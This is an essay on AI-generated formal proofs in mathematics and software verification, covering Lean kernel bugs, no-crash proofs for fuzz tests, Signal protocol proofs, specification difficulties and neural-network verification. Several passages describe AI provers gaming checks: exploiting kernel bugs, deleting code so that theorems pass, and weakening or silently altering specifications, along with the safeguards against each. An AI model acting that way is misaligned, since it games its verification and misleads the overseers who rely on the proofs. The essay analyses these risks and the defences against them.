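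Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels he ran accepted the short version, which proves the same theorems. Line counts in such announcements are therefore a poor measure of a proof's difficulty.

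Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but are still working out why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of several AI systems. The 22 November version ran to 265 pages and still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other claims, none of which it proved outright.

### How far to trust the checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel that made it possible to prove any false statement. De Moura, who created Lean, says his team pushed a fix within an hour of the formal bug report. The false proof also passed an old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because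 of an unrelated bug. That bug had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

AI is making such bugs easier to find and is helping to remove them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche. Claude wrote it under close human supervision, along with a proof that its checking method is consistent. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still make it go wrong, so the team made a second version in another programming language. A false proof would now have to get past several checkers with different weaknesses.

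Bugs in proof checkers matter more for safety than for mathematics, because people may not trust the AI system that writes a safety proof. Such a system might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) reports that Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen an AI agent try this without being asked to. Running several checkers is still an easy precaution, at least for now. De Moura warns that the present way of running outside checkers will not scale to the largest libraries, some of which already exceed 50 million lines.

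### What carries over to safety

Guessing and checking proofs works the same way whatever the subject. If someone can state in Lean that a program or a controller has a certain property, the same models can look for a proof, the same checkers can test it, and a team of agents can divide it into smaller theorems. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, it matters that a proof exists, but its contents hardly matter. This suits safety work well, since a grid operator does not need an elegant proof.

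Proofs about software are harder to maintain than proofs in mathematics. A theorem about prime numbers stays the same, but people keep changing software, and a change can break the proof. It was therefore worth the effort for the seL4 team to organize its proofs for easy repair. Langley suggests that easy repair may matter much less with enough automation, because an AI system could write a new proof after each change. If so, the objection that AI-written proofs are ugly and hard to reuse counts for less in safety than in mathematics.

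Safety programs also lack most of what made the mathematical results quick to trust. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had agreed on. It has no accepted model of a power grid, and nobody has agreed on a definition of serious harm that could go into a theorem. Formal statements can be hard to write even in mathematics, where experts agree on the concepts. A recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a well-known open problem, in Lean needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because the library lacked the necessary concepts.

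The agents that formalized Fermat and the finite simple groups also had detailed human arguments to follow. Most safety properties of AI systems have no such argument, and many may be false. The Riemann proof shows that AI can find a long argument on its own when the theorem is true. But if a search for a safety proof fails, people may not know whether the system is unsafe or the prover is too weak, unless the prover finds a counterexample. A counterexample would be useful because engineers could fix the defect and try again.

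Mistakes in the statement are also harder to notice in safety work than in mathematics. A mathematician who states a theorem too strongly will often find out, because a false statement has no proof, and so will an engineer whose specification is too strict. But a specification that is too loose, like the one for the battery, makes the proof easier, and a better prover will only finish it sooner.

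## AI proofs about real software

People proved things about software long before AI could help, but mostly about small programs that experts had designed for the purpose. In October and November 2026, two teams used AI to write proofs about software already in wide use. Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, proved that hundreds of test programs for open-source libraries cannot crash. Google DeepMind proved several security properties of the code that encrypts Signal messages.

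### From a program to a theorem

Both teams worked on machine code, the instructions that a processor executes. Proving anything about machine code requires a mathematical model of the machine. The model represents the computer's state as a list of numbers: the contents of memory and of the processor's own small storage slots, and the address of the next instruction. Each instruction is a rule that turns one state into the next. If an instruction reads memory that the program does not own, the rule leads to a crash. The proof also requires a model of the operating system. When a program asks Linux for memory, this model has to allow for every answer Linux might give, including a refusal.

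With such a model, an engineer can write the specification as a theorem, for example "for every input smaller than 64 MB and every response from the operating system, the program ends normally". The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing each one is impossible. A proof can cover them all with a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however many times a loop repeats.

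Suppose a program reads a buffer of n bytes one at a time, using a counter i that starts at 0. While i < n, the loop reads byte i and then adds 1 to i. The invariant i ≤ n is true at the start. If it is true at the top of a round and the loop continues, then i < n, so the read stays inside the buffer and i is still at most n afterwards. By induction, the program never reads past the end, whatever the buffer's length. A proof assistant can check this argument like any mathematical proof.

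Engineers can also work with the source code or a simplified description of the program, but then more of the system stays in the trusted base. One risk is a bug in the software the program depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, an access beyond the end of a block of memory, in the Lean runtime, the support code that Lean programs need to run.

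A simplified description can also differ from the real program. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalize one of the company's software kits in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept in *The proof is in the spec* that the bugs were real, but say a run like this does not yet establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own formal model and specification.

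### Turning tests into theorems

Most existing software has no specification to prove it against. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using tests that developers had already written instead. Many open-source projects have fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library and check whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these tests continuously. A fuzz test checks only the inputs it tries, but Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications that cover every input under 64 MB.

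Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critique from the National University of Singapore, explain how the system works:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn silent memory errors into crashes.
2. Software combines this program with Theorem's models of RISC-V and Linux and generates the theorem that the test always passes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
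3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that one.

In the last step, an AI system that may edit the program can cheat by removing whatever might crash, which makes the theorem easy to prove. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited a log of all the patches.

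In a few weeks, Claude proved the theorems for 239 of these test programs, or entry points, across 123 libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

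Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. A patch for a real bug improves the library even if Claude never finishes the theorem.

The 239 entry points include only the successes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, and proofs for targets that needed no code changes. Lim and colleagues counted 32 libraries with public proofs, so outsiders can recheck about a quarter of the 123 libraries. Anthropic may be holding back the other proofs because a patch reveals the bug it fixes.

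The theorems cover only single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of RISC-V, while most phones and laptops use other processors. Much of the assurance should carry over to other machines, because a memory error in the source code would usually have triggered the added checks, but this is an inference outside the proof. The trusted base includes the processor and Linux models, the theorem statements, the Rocq kernel, and the computer that runs it.

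### What a no-crash proof leaves out

Lim and colleagues show how a library can have a dangerous bug even when its fuzz test provably never crashes. Their example library opens a stream of data, reads from it in pieces, and closes it. Before each read, it should check how many bytes are left in the stream, but it checks the total size instead. A program that reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more will read 16 bytes beyond the end. The fuzz test reads only once, so the theorem "this test never crashes" is true and can be proved without fixing the bug.

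They then found that, across 29 of the libraries with public proofs, the fuzz tests call an average of 22.1% of the functions that each library offers to other programs. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure is 6.5%. These percentages may make the proofs look narrower than they are, because one public function can run a large part of a library's internal code. The percentages also don't reflect problems like the double read, because a test can call every function but in only one order.

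Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of test that treats the input bytes as a list of instructions, such as "open, read this much, read again, close." It skips any step that breaks the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, so every input represents a legitimate use of the library. A proof that this test never crashes would cover every well-behaved program that uses the functions in it. AI agents wrote such tests for the 29 libraries, raising the average share of each library's functions included to 89.3%, and the team needed only a light review to approve them. The team excluded OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two important encryption libraries, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a test for all of them would be too large to review properly.

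Lim and colleagues have released these theorems as open challenges. They are harder than Anthropic's because the library's internal state carries over from one call to the next, so the prover has to find an invariant that holds after any legal sequence of calls. For the example library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream, and the bug breaks it. Running the new tests as ordinary fuzz tests has exposed new bugs. That supports the criticism, although the team specializes in fuzzing and is promoting its own alternative.

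Even a proof that covered every legal use would establish only that the library does not crash. A login page that never crashes could still accept the wrong password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this kind, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

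Some of the fuzz tests check more than crashes. A test may compress some data, decompress it, and fail if the result differs from the original. Proving that this test always passes proves that compression loses nothing, at least for the inputs and settings in the test. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the public zlib standard. Microsoft aims for the same level of assurance in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure. Its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company writes new algorithms in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and verifies them in Lean against a precise mathematical specification. Cryptography and file formats suit this approach because a public standard defines what the code should compute.

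### Signal's encryption code

Google DeepMind tried to prove a much stronger property than the absence of crashes. Its target was libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which also protects messages on WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes specifications in Lean with human guidance. Human experts reviewed every specification. A formal model covers AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use. A team of prover agents works without human help. Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if it matches the approved specification, so the provers cannot make their job easier by changing the theorem.

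The main theorems cover the handshake, in which two people's devices agree on a first secret key, and the "ratchet", which keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. The agents proved four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: outsiders cannot learn the first shared key.
- Authentication: a person's device can tell that it is communicating with the intended contact.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
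- Post-compromise security: after a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the devices have exchanged fresh keys.

Some of the proofs are symbolic and treat encryption as unbreakable without the key. Others are computational and limit the chance that an attacker with realistic computing power will succeed, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their results as the first proofs to connect such protocol-level guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. By contrast, the developers of earlier verified software, such as seL4, usually wrote it with a proof in mind.

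The proof is about 6.5 million lines of Lean, according to the technical report. The short description attached to Google DeepMind's online announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". But the text of the announcement gives "over six million", as quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). The lower figure is probably left over from an earlier count, although Google has not explained it. The difference does not affect what the theorems guarantee.

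People do have to trust the specifications and the machine model, which total about 26,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a reasonable speed for careful code review, one person could read them in a little over three working weeks. The agents also audited the finished work and marked one percent of the codebase for human review. If "codebase" means all 6.5 million lines, that is another 65,000 lines, so the human share of the work was small relative to the whole but still a lot of reading.

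DeepMind also tested whether its specifications were strict enough to catch real flaws. It ran AlphaProof Code on older versions of Signal with vulnerabilities that Signal's developers had long since fixed. The system identified the flaws and could not complete the proofs. This is good evidence that the specifications are not so loose that flawed code would pass, at least for the kinds of mistakes people already knew about. The system found no new flaws in the current code.

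In June 2026 the Lean project (2026) described a "moonshot" to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust source code, with Signal, Lean's developers and Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation as partners. Five months later DeepMind had proofs about the machine code for part of the protocol, from a project that took four weeks.

The proofs cover only part of libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that DeepMind verified a small compiled program that uses the library to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what DeepMind left out: group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. Proofs about encryption also can't stop an attacker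 who controls the phone's operating system from reading messages on the screen.

### Whether verified software resists attack

The best evidence from before AI-written proofs comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the program in 2012 to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. Engineers in the program rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They verified the critical components and used the seL4 microkernel to separate them from unverified software.

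In 2015 a team of professional hackers spent six weeks attacking Little Bird's computer. DARPA gave them access to a part that ran non-critical functions such as the camera, but they could not get from there to the rest of the system. Hackers had easily taken over the original software.

This was one trial with one team of attackers, and AI now finds software flaws much faster than people did in 2015. The team failed to break in over six weeks, but a longer attack might have succeeded. Still, the result is evidence that the proved properties were the ones that mattered to a real attacker, which a proof alone cannot establish.

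The HACMS engineers did not have to verify the camera software, because the verified kernel kept it away from the flight controls. A program to secure the computers around an AI system could likewise concentrate on verifying the parts that enforce separation.

The proof guarantees that separation only if its model of the hardware is accurate. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that uses a processor's guesses about upcoming instructions to leak data between programs. Hardware models usually leave out the timing effects that Spectre exploits, so a proof based on one can be valid while the processor leaks data.

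### The cost of proof per line of code

The seL4 proof took half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for each line of C. CompCert, a C compiler also verified by hand, needed proofs eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the developers of Dafny, a programming language for verified software.

| Project | Code | Property | Lines of proof | Time |
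|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 8,700 lines of C | Does what its specification states | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem, with AI | 239 compiled test programs | No crash on any input under 64 MB | About 180 million | A few weeks |
| Google DeepMind, with AI | One compiled program for Signal messaging | Secrecy and authentication | About 6.5 million | Four weeks |

Claude's proofs cover only the code that the tests reach, and mostly only whether that code crashes. The seL4 proof rules out crashes and establishes much more, so comparing the two by lines of code greatly overstates the speedup. The 29 libraries that Lim and colleagues studied have about a million lines of code in total, which would take roughly 2,300 person-years to verify by hand at the seL4 rate. Claude took a few weeks to produce its proofs for these and 94 other libraries.

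Counting lines of proof instead of lines of code can overstate the work done, because AI systems write long-winded proofs. Claude's rewrite of the Riemann hypothesis proof, which Rubinstein checked with six kernels, was about 220 times shorter than the original. If the 180 million lines are equally padded, a tight version would have about 800,000. Writing those by hand at the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year would take about 80 person-years, or about 45 excluding the time that team spent on tools and libraries.

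Fifteen people signed Anthropic's post. If all of them worked on the proofs full-time for four weeks, that is a little over one person-year, and the labor speedup would be roughly 40 to 70 times. This estimate leaves out any earlier work on the machine models and tools, as well as the cost of computing, which Lim and colleagues say still needs to come down. It also uses a padding factor that is a guess borrowed from mathematics.

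A more direct comparison gives a smaller speedup, of four to five times. The Lean project reports that verifying the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for digital assets, took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. The borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. An expert directed the project closely, and the proof covers the language's design rather than compiled code. The estimate comes from the people who did the work, so it may be off in either direction.

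No one has done the DeepMind project's proofs by hand, so the labor saved can't be measured directly. Even if all nine people who wrote the technical report worked full-time for the four weeks, the project took about eight person-months, not counting the development of AlphaProof Code. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for a comparably ambitious property of a different kind of program. For a well-defined task, with a model of the machine in place and computing power available, AI has probably cut the labor of proof by a factor of at least ten, and by considerably more for repetitive proofs such as the no-crash theorems.

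### Which steps are now cheap

The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification is rare: engineers lack tools for many languages, using the tools is expensive, and developers may not adopt verified code. AI has done the most to reduce the expense. The seL4 microkernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, so if the proof had taken no work, the project would have needed about one-eleventh of the effort. The gain is smaller for a project in which people spend most of their time working out what to prove.

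The tools are also getting easier to use, because formal models now exist for two common kinds of machine code and a team can reuse each model for any program that runs on that kind of processor. Both teams worked on machine code, so they did not need a separate model for C or Rust. Software in an old language with no formal definition could in principle be verified the same way, as long as a compiler can produce machine code that the model covers.

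When proofs take little effort to produce, developers can also keep a guarantee as their software changes, because an agent can redo the proof after each change. Kleppmann thinks proofs are particularly useful for code written by AI, and would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have a human review it.

The most immediate use of AI proofs in a provable-safety program is verifying the ordinary software around AI systems, such as the operating system, the encryption between computers, and the sandbox that confines an AI model during tests. A small team could now do this work in months instead of decades, provided that the machine models cover the hardware. Existing machine models leave gaps. Anthropic's handles only single-threaded programs, but much of this software runs many threads at once.

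The software that runs a neural network can be free of crashes even when the network gives harmful advice, and nobody has yet written a theorem that would rule out such advice. AI could probably prove within weeks that a power grid's control software never crashes and that outsiders cannot forge its commands. Proving that the software prevents blackouts would also require an accurate model of the grid and an exact definition of a blackout.

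## What cheap proofs leave undone: specifications, world models and adoption

Before a verified controller can prevent blackouts, people have to do more than prove it correct. They also have to define a blackout, model the grid accurately enough for the proof to apply to it, and persuade the grid's operator to install the controller. AI has cut the labor of some proofs by a factor of ten or more, but there is little evidence of a comparable gain in this other work, which probably accounts for most of the program's minimum duration.

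### From "does not crash" to "does not harm people"

An insulin pump reads a patient's blood sugar every few minutes and decides how much insulin to deliver. The requirement that its software never crashes is easy to state: the program must keep running for every sensor reading and every response from the operating system. An engineer can turn this requirement into a theorem without knowing anything about diabetes.

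"Does not harm the patient" is much harder to state. The engineer might start with "never delivers more than a fixed dose per hour". A pump that delivers no insulin satisfies this requirement, but a patient who depends on it would soon be dangerously ill.

The engineer might then require that blood sugar always stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, a common target range. No pump can guarantee this, because patients eat large meals and go running. The theorem is false, so no prover will find a proof. To make it true, the engineer has to assume that the patient announces meals in advance, that the sensor is accurate to within some margin, and that the patient's body responds to insulin according to certain equations. The new theorem may be provable, but it applies only to patients who fit these assumptions.

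Since some patients won't fit, a realistic requirement has to allow some risk, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of dangerously low blood sugar. A pump set to avoid low blood sugar more strictly will allow more high blood sugar, which damages the body over time. Doctors, patients and regulators may disagree about the right balance, and mathematics cannot settle it. Ammann lists this among the open problems of the Safeguarded AI programme, which is seeking ways for the people affected by a specification to deliberate over the risks it accepts.

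Specifications are even harder to write when the harm could occur outside the system. In a 2024 online discussion of provable safety, one skeptic asked how anyone would specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. Ordinary messages could trigger such a bug, so the specification would have to describe every server the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found. A chatbot's specification would similarly have to account for the people it talks to, because an explanation of how much of a painkiller is dangerous helps a nurse but could harm someone else.

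Tegmark and Omohundro suggest postponing requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and starting with ones that are easy to state, such as blocking access to a computer without valid credentials. This order is sensible, but even the easy example has a gap, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. They want people to stay in charge of writing specifications, with help from AI.

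### Has the bottleneck moved?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, which operations can be interrupted, and whether the computer can run out of memory. If they specify the wrong property, even a valid proof won't show that the queue works as intended.

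Their company sells formal verification, including this kind of expert work, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the AI projects of 2026 support it. Claude could prove no-crash theorems for hundreds of programs because software generated the theorems automatically. For Signal, Google DeepMind needed people to review the specifications, which are part of about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

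The same problem affects ordinary programming with AI, as the Microsoft researcher Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization*. A user might ask for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that appears more than once. Both readings of the request are reasonable. A formal specification would remove the ambiguity, but only the user knows which specification is right.

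Quick proofs help with requirements that are too strict, because an engineer can now try ten versions in the time one used to take and learn from those that turn out to be false. People need another way to notice requirements that are too loose.

### How well AI drafts specifications

AI can already write useful specifications. Lahiri reports an experiment in which language models wrote postconditions, which are statements that must be true of a function's output. The experiment used hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, and the postconditions caught one in eight. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, and GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, so current models can probably do better.

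Lahiri also describes a way to measure a specification's quality before anyone has written the program. A sound specification accepts correct outputs, and a complete one rejects incorrect outputs. A computer can estimate both properties from a few examples with known answers. It estimates completeness by corrupting the answers and counting how many the specification rejects.

Suppose the program has to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every element of the result appears in both lists and that the result has no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. Four corrupted answers might be:

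- 2, 5, which the specification rejects because 5 is not in both lists.
- 2, 2, which it rejects because of the repeat.
- 2 alone, which it accepts.
- The empty list, which it also accepts.

The specification catches only half of these errors, and a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Also requiring every element that is in both lists to appear in the result fixes this. Automated checks of this kind found the flaw that the reviewers had missed.

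These checks still depend on someone supplying the right answers. With a system called TiCoder, the user can supply them with little effort. The system has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on short benchmark problems, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. Few people could answer such questions about a power grid, where the right output may depend on equipment hundreds of miles away.

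### When one AI writes the requirement and the proof

An AI system that writes both the requirement and the proof can finish its task by weakening the requirement. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to do this. A model can also weaken the requirement without this incentive, because models tend to correct what they translate.

One of their examples comes from FaithformBench, a test that gives AI translators deliberately wrong mathematics. The claim to translate was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The translator wrote the claim in Lean but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. All the specially trained translators in the test made silent changes of this kind, and those that were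 best at translating correct statements made the most.

Tolmach and Klaus cite other studies with similar findings. One AI agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that AI had written for programs. Adding a second AI system to review the work therefore helps but leaves many errors in place.

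Models of software have the same weakness. When researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a real program, keeps copies of its data in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook description from the appendix of the original research paper. That description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on whether they matched the code.

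Some safeguards take little effort. People can finalize the specification before the prover starts and forbid the prover to change it, as DeepMind did with Signal. They can also have the prover show that the assumptions can all be true at once, which would have exposed the impossible 3ˣ = 5. Engineers can run a model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. None of these can establish that the requirement is the one people wanted.

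### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Software is the easiest thing to model because engineers can run the real program alongside the model. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about the physical world face much deeper problems, and Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, replied in the same online discussion.

Dickson's basic objection was that a proof applies to symbols, and we have no complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the program but not the landing itself, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian atmosphere. Dickson cited an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in a Mars mission.

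Omohundro replied that engineers already model many physical things well enough to trust them. The world has about five million bridges, and they rarely collapse. Engineers could write their design rules in Lean and require an AI system to prove that its bridge follows them. Another participant objected that these rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that present rules would probably fail against a powerful adversary, and wanted proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of adversaries. That would work if engineers could specify the class correctly, which is also hard.

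The sharpest exchange was about DNA synthesis machines. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has roughly 36 trillion cells. Modelers would also need detailed measurements of a body to start from. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

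Omohundro accepted that nobody can predict whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful. He proposed instead that the machine make only sequences a governing body had digitally signed, and that it erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. This is a strong reply because the requirement is easy to state exactly and needs no model of the human body, and AI could now probably prove the signature-checking software correct within weeks. But the governing body still has to judge, without a proof, which sequences are harmful, and the tamper detection relies on a model of the hardware.

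Many provable-safety proposals likewise replace "does no harm" with "does only what someone approved", which a prover can handle, and leave people to judge what is harmful.

Dickson also expected guarantees about the world to last only a short time, as the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula in the guaranteed safe AI framework implies. Omohundro answered that a proof need not simulate the future step by step. The energy of an ideal spring never changes, so a physicist can put an upper bound on how far it will ever stretch without calculating its path. Ammann's programme aims to train neural networks to find similar quantities, called certificates, for complicated systems such as power grids. Checking a certificate takes much less computation than finding one. But a certificate holds only while the equations describe the system accurately, and they can stop doing so as the system changes, for example when a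 spring rusts. The programme therefore also plans to check incoming measurements against the model while the system runs.

Dickson also objected that a buyer cannot tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof, and would need continual inspections to be sure. This still holds for hardware, despite Omohundro's hope for tamper-proof devices, and Ammann treats it as unsolved in 2026. Software is easier to check because someone who has a copy of a program can compare it byte by byte with the verified version, but a person using a chatbot over the internet has no copy to compare.

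Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped much with models and specifications. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, which turned out to be too cautious. Omohundro also expected AI to rapidly turn all scientific and engineering knowledge into formal models, but in May 2026 Ammann's programme was still designing a common language for such models. So far Omohundro has been right about provers, but Dickson has been right about nearly all the work that precedes a proof, such as writing models and specifications.

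### How large a neural network people can verify

A neural network is at least a precise mathematical object, so it needs no approximate model, but its size makes it hard to verify. A verifier starts with a range of possible inputs and calculates the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, ending with limits on the output.

These limits are often too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy x, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron, here 0 to 1, can only bound the output between −1 and 1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.6. If it splits the problem into x from 0 to 0.5 and x from 0.5 to 1, it can bound the output between −0.5 and 0.5 in each half, and the proof succeeds.

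Splitting each input's range in half gives 32 cases for a network with five inputs. For a small color image with 3,072 input values, the number of cases has 925 digits. Verifiers use cleverer limits and more careful splits, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best verifiers therefore usually give up completeness to handle large networks, which means they may fail to settle a true property, although they do not certify a false one.

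The field holds an annual competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample. The networks and properties varied widely:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Winner's result |
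|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Sensible advice over ranges of flight conditions | All 186 settled |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | Grid limits hold, within a tolerance, when demand shifts | 68 of 69 settled |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same when each pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 settled |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same after small changes to between one and all of the pixel values | All 18 settled |

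VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition, but its 18 properties cover only 18 particular images and small changes to them. Proving these properties establishes nothing about other images, or even about whether the original labels were right. Properties that cover every state a system could be in are closer to what a safety case needs, and in the competition these were tested only on control networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

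Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two small vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their test images correctly. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems about them. This may be a real advance, but the organizers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the test would rarely reveal whether a program certified false properties. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

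Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition correctly classifies 84% of a standard set of small images, and a verifier could prove that its answers stay correct after tiny changes for 66% of the images. For changes four times as large, similar networks classify only about 57% correctly, and the proofs cover about 35%.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck, a neural-network verifier, in two months. It came second out of 13, close behind a program that several universities had developed over years. This suggests that AI can shorten the software work in this field, although Vibecheck combines mostly known techniques and its makers were already experts.

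The competition's proofs are also weaker than proofs in Lean, because no small kernel checks them. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that others can check.

Language models are also hard to verify because they accept so many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that only observes a model's answers would have to try essentially all of them in the worst case. Researchers therefore have to restrict the prompts to a set with a simple structure, such as those that fit a fixed pattern, but an attacker can use prompts outside that set, which the proof doesn't cover.

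One test in the competition shows what people can do today. It uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, and a tiny network to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Verifiers check whether the tiny network gives the right answer throughout a region of numbers around each sentence and its rephrasings. The winner settled all 1,080 cases, and in 662 of them the network gave a wrong answer somewhere in the region. Even a proof in every case would have covered only the tiny network, not the language model that produces its inputs.

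### Turning a network into readable code

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would avoid this problem by replacing the trained network with ordinary code. A second AI system would extract the network's algorithms and write them as a program, which a prover would check against a specification. Suppose a network has learned to sort lists. The second system might find that the network repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining number, and write a short program that does the same. A prover could then prove that the program sorts every list.

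An advantage of the plan is that nobody has to prove that the code matches the network. If engineers run only the code, the proof about the code is enough, and they can check with ordinary tests whether it is still useful. If they keep the network because the code is less capable, they still have to verify the network.

The abilities people most want from language models may have no short description. Code that captured everything a model has learned about grammar, medicine and human behavior might be as large and unreadable as the network. It would also need a specification, and nobody has one for good medical advice. In the 2024 discussion, Omohundro made the narrower and much more plausible claim that engineers can often distill the behavior needed for a particular task into simple code with provable properties.

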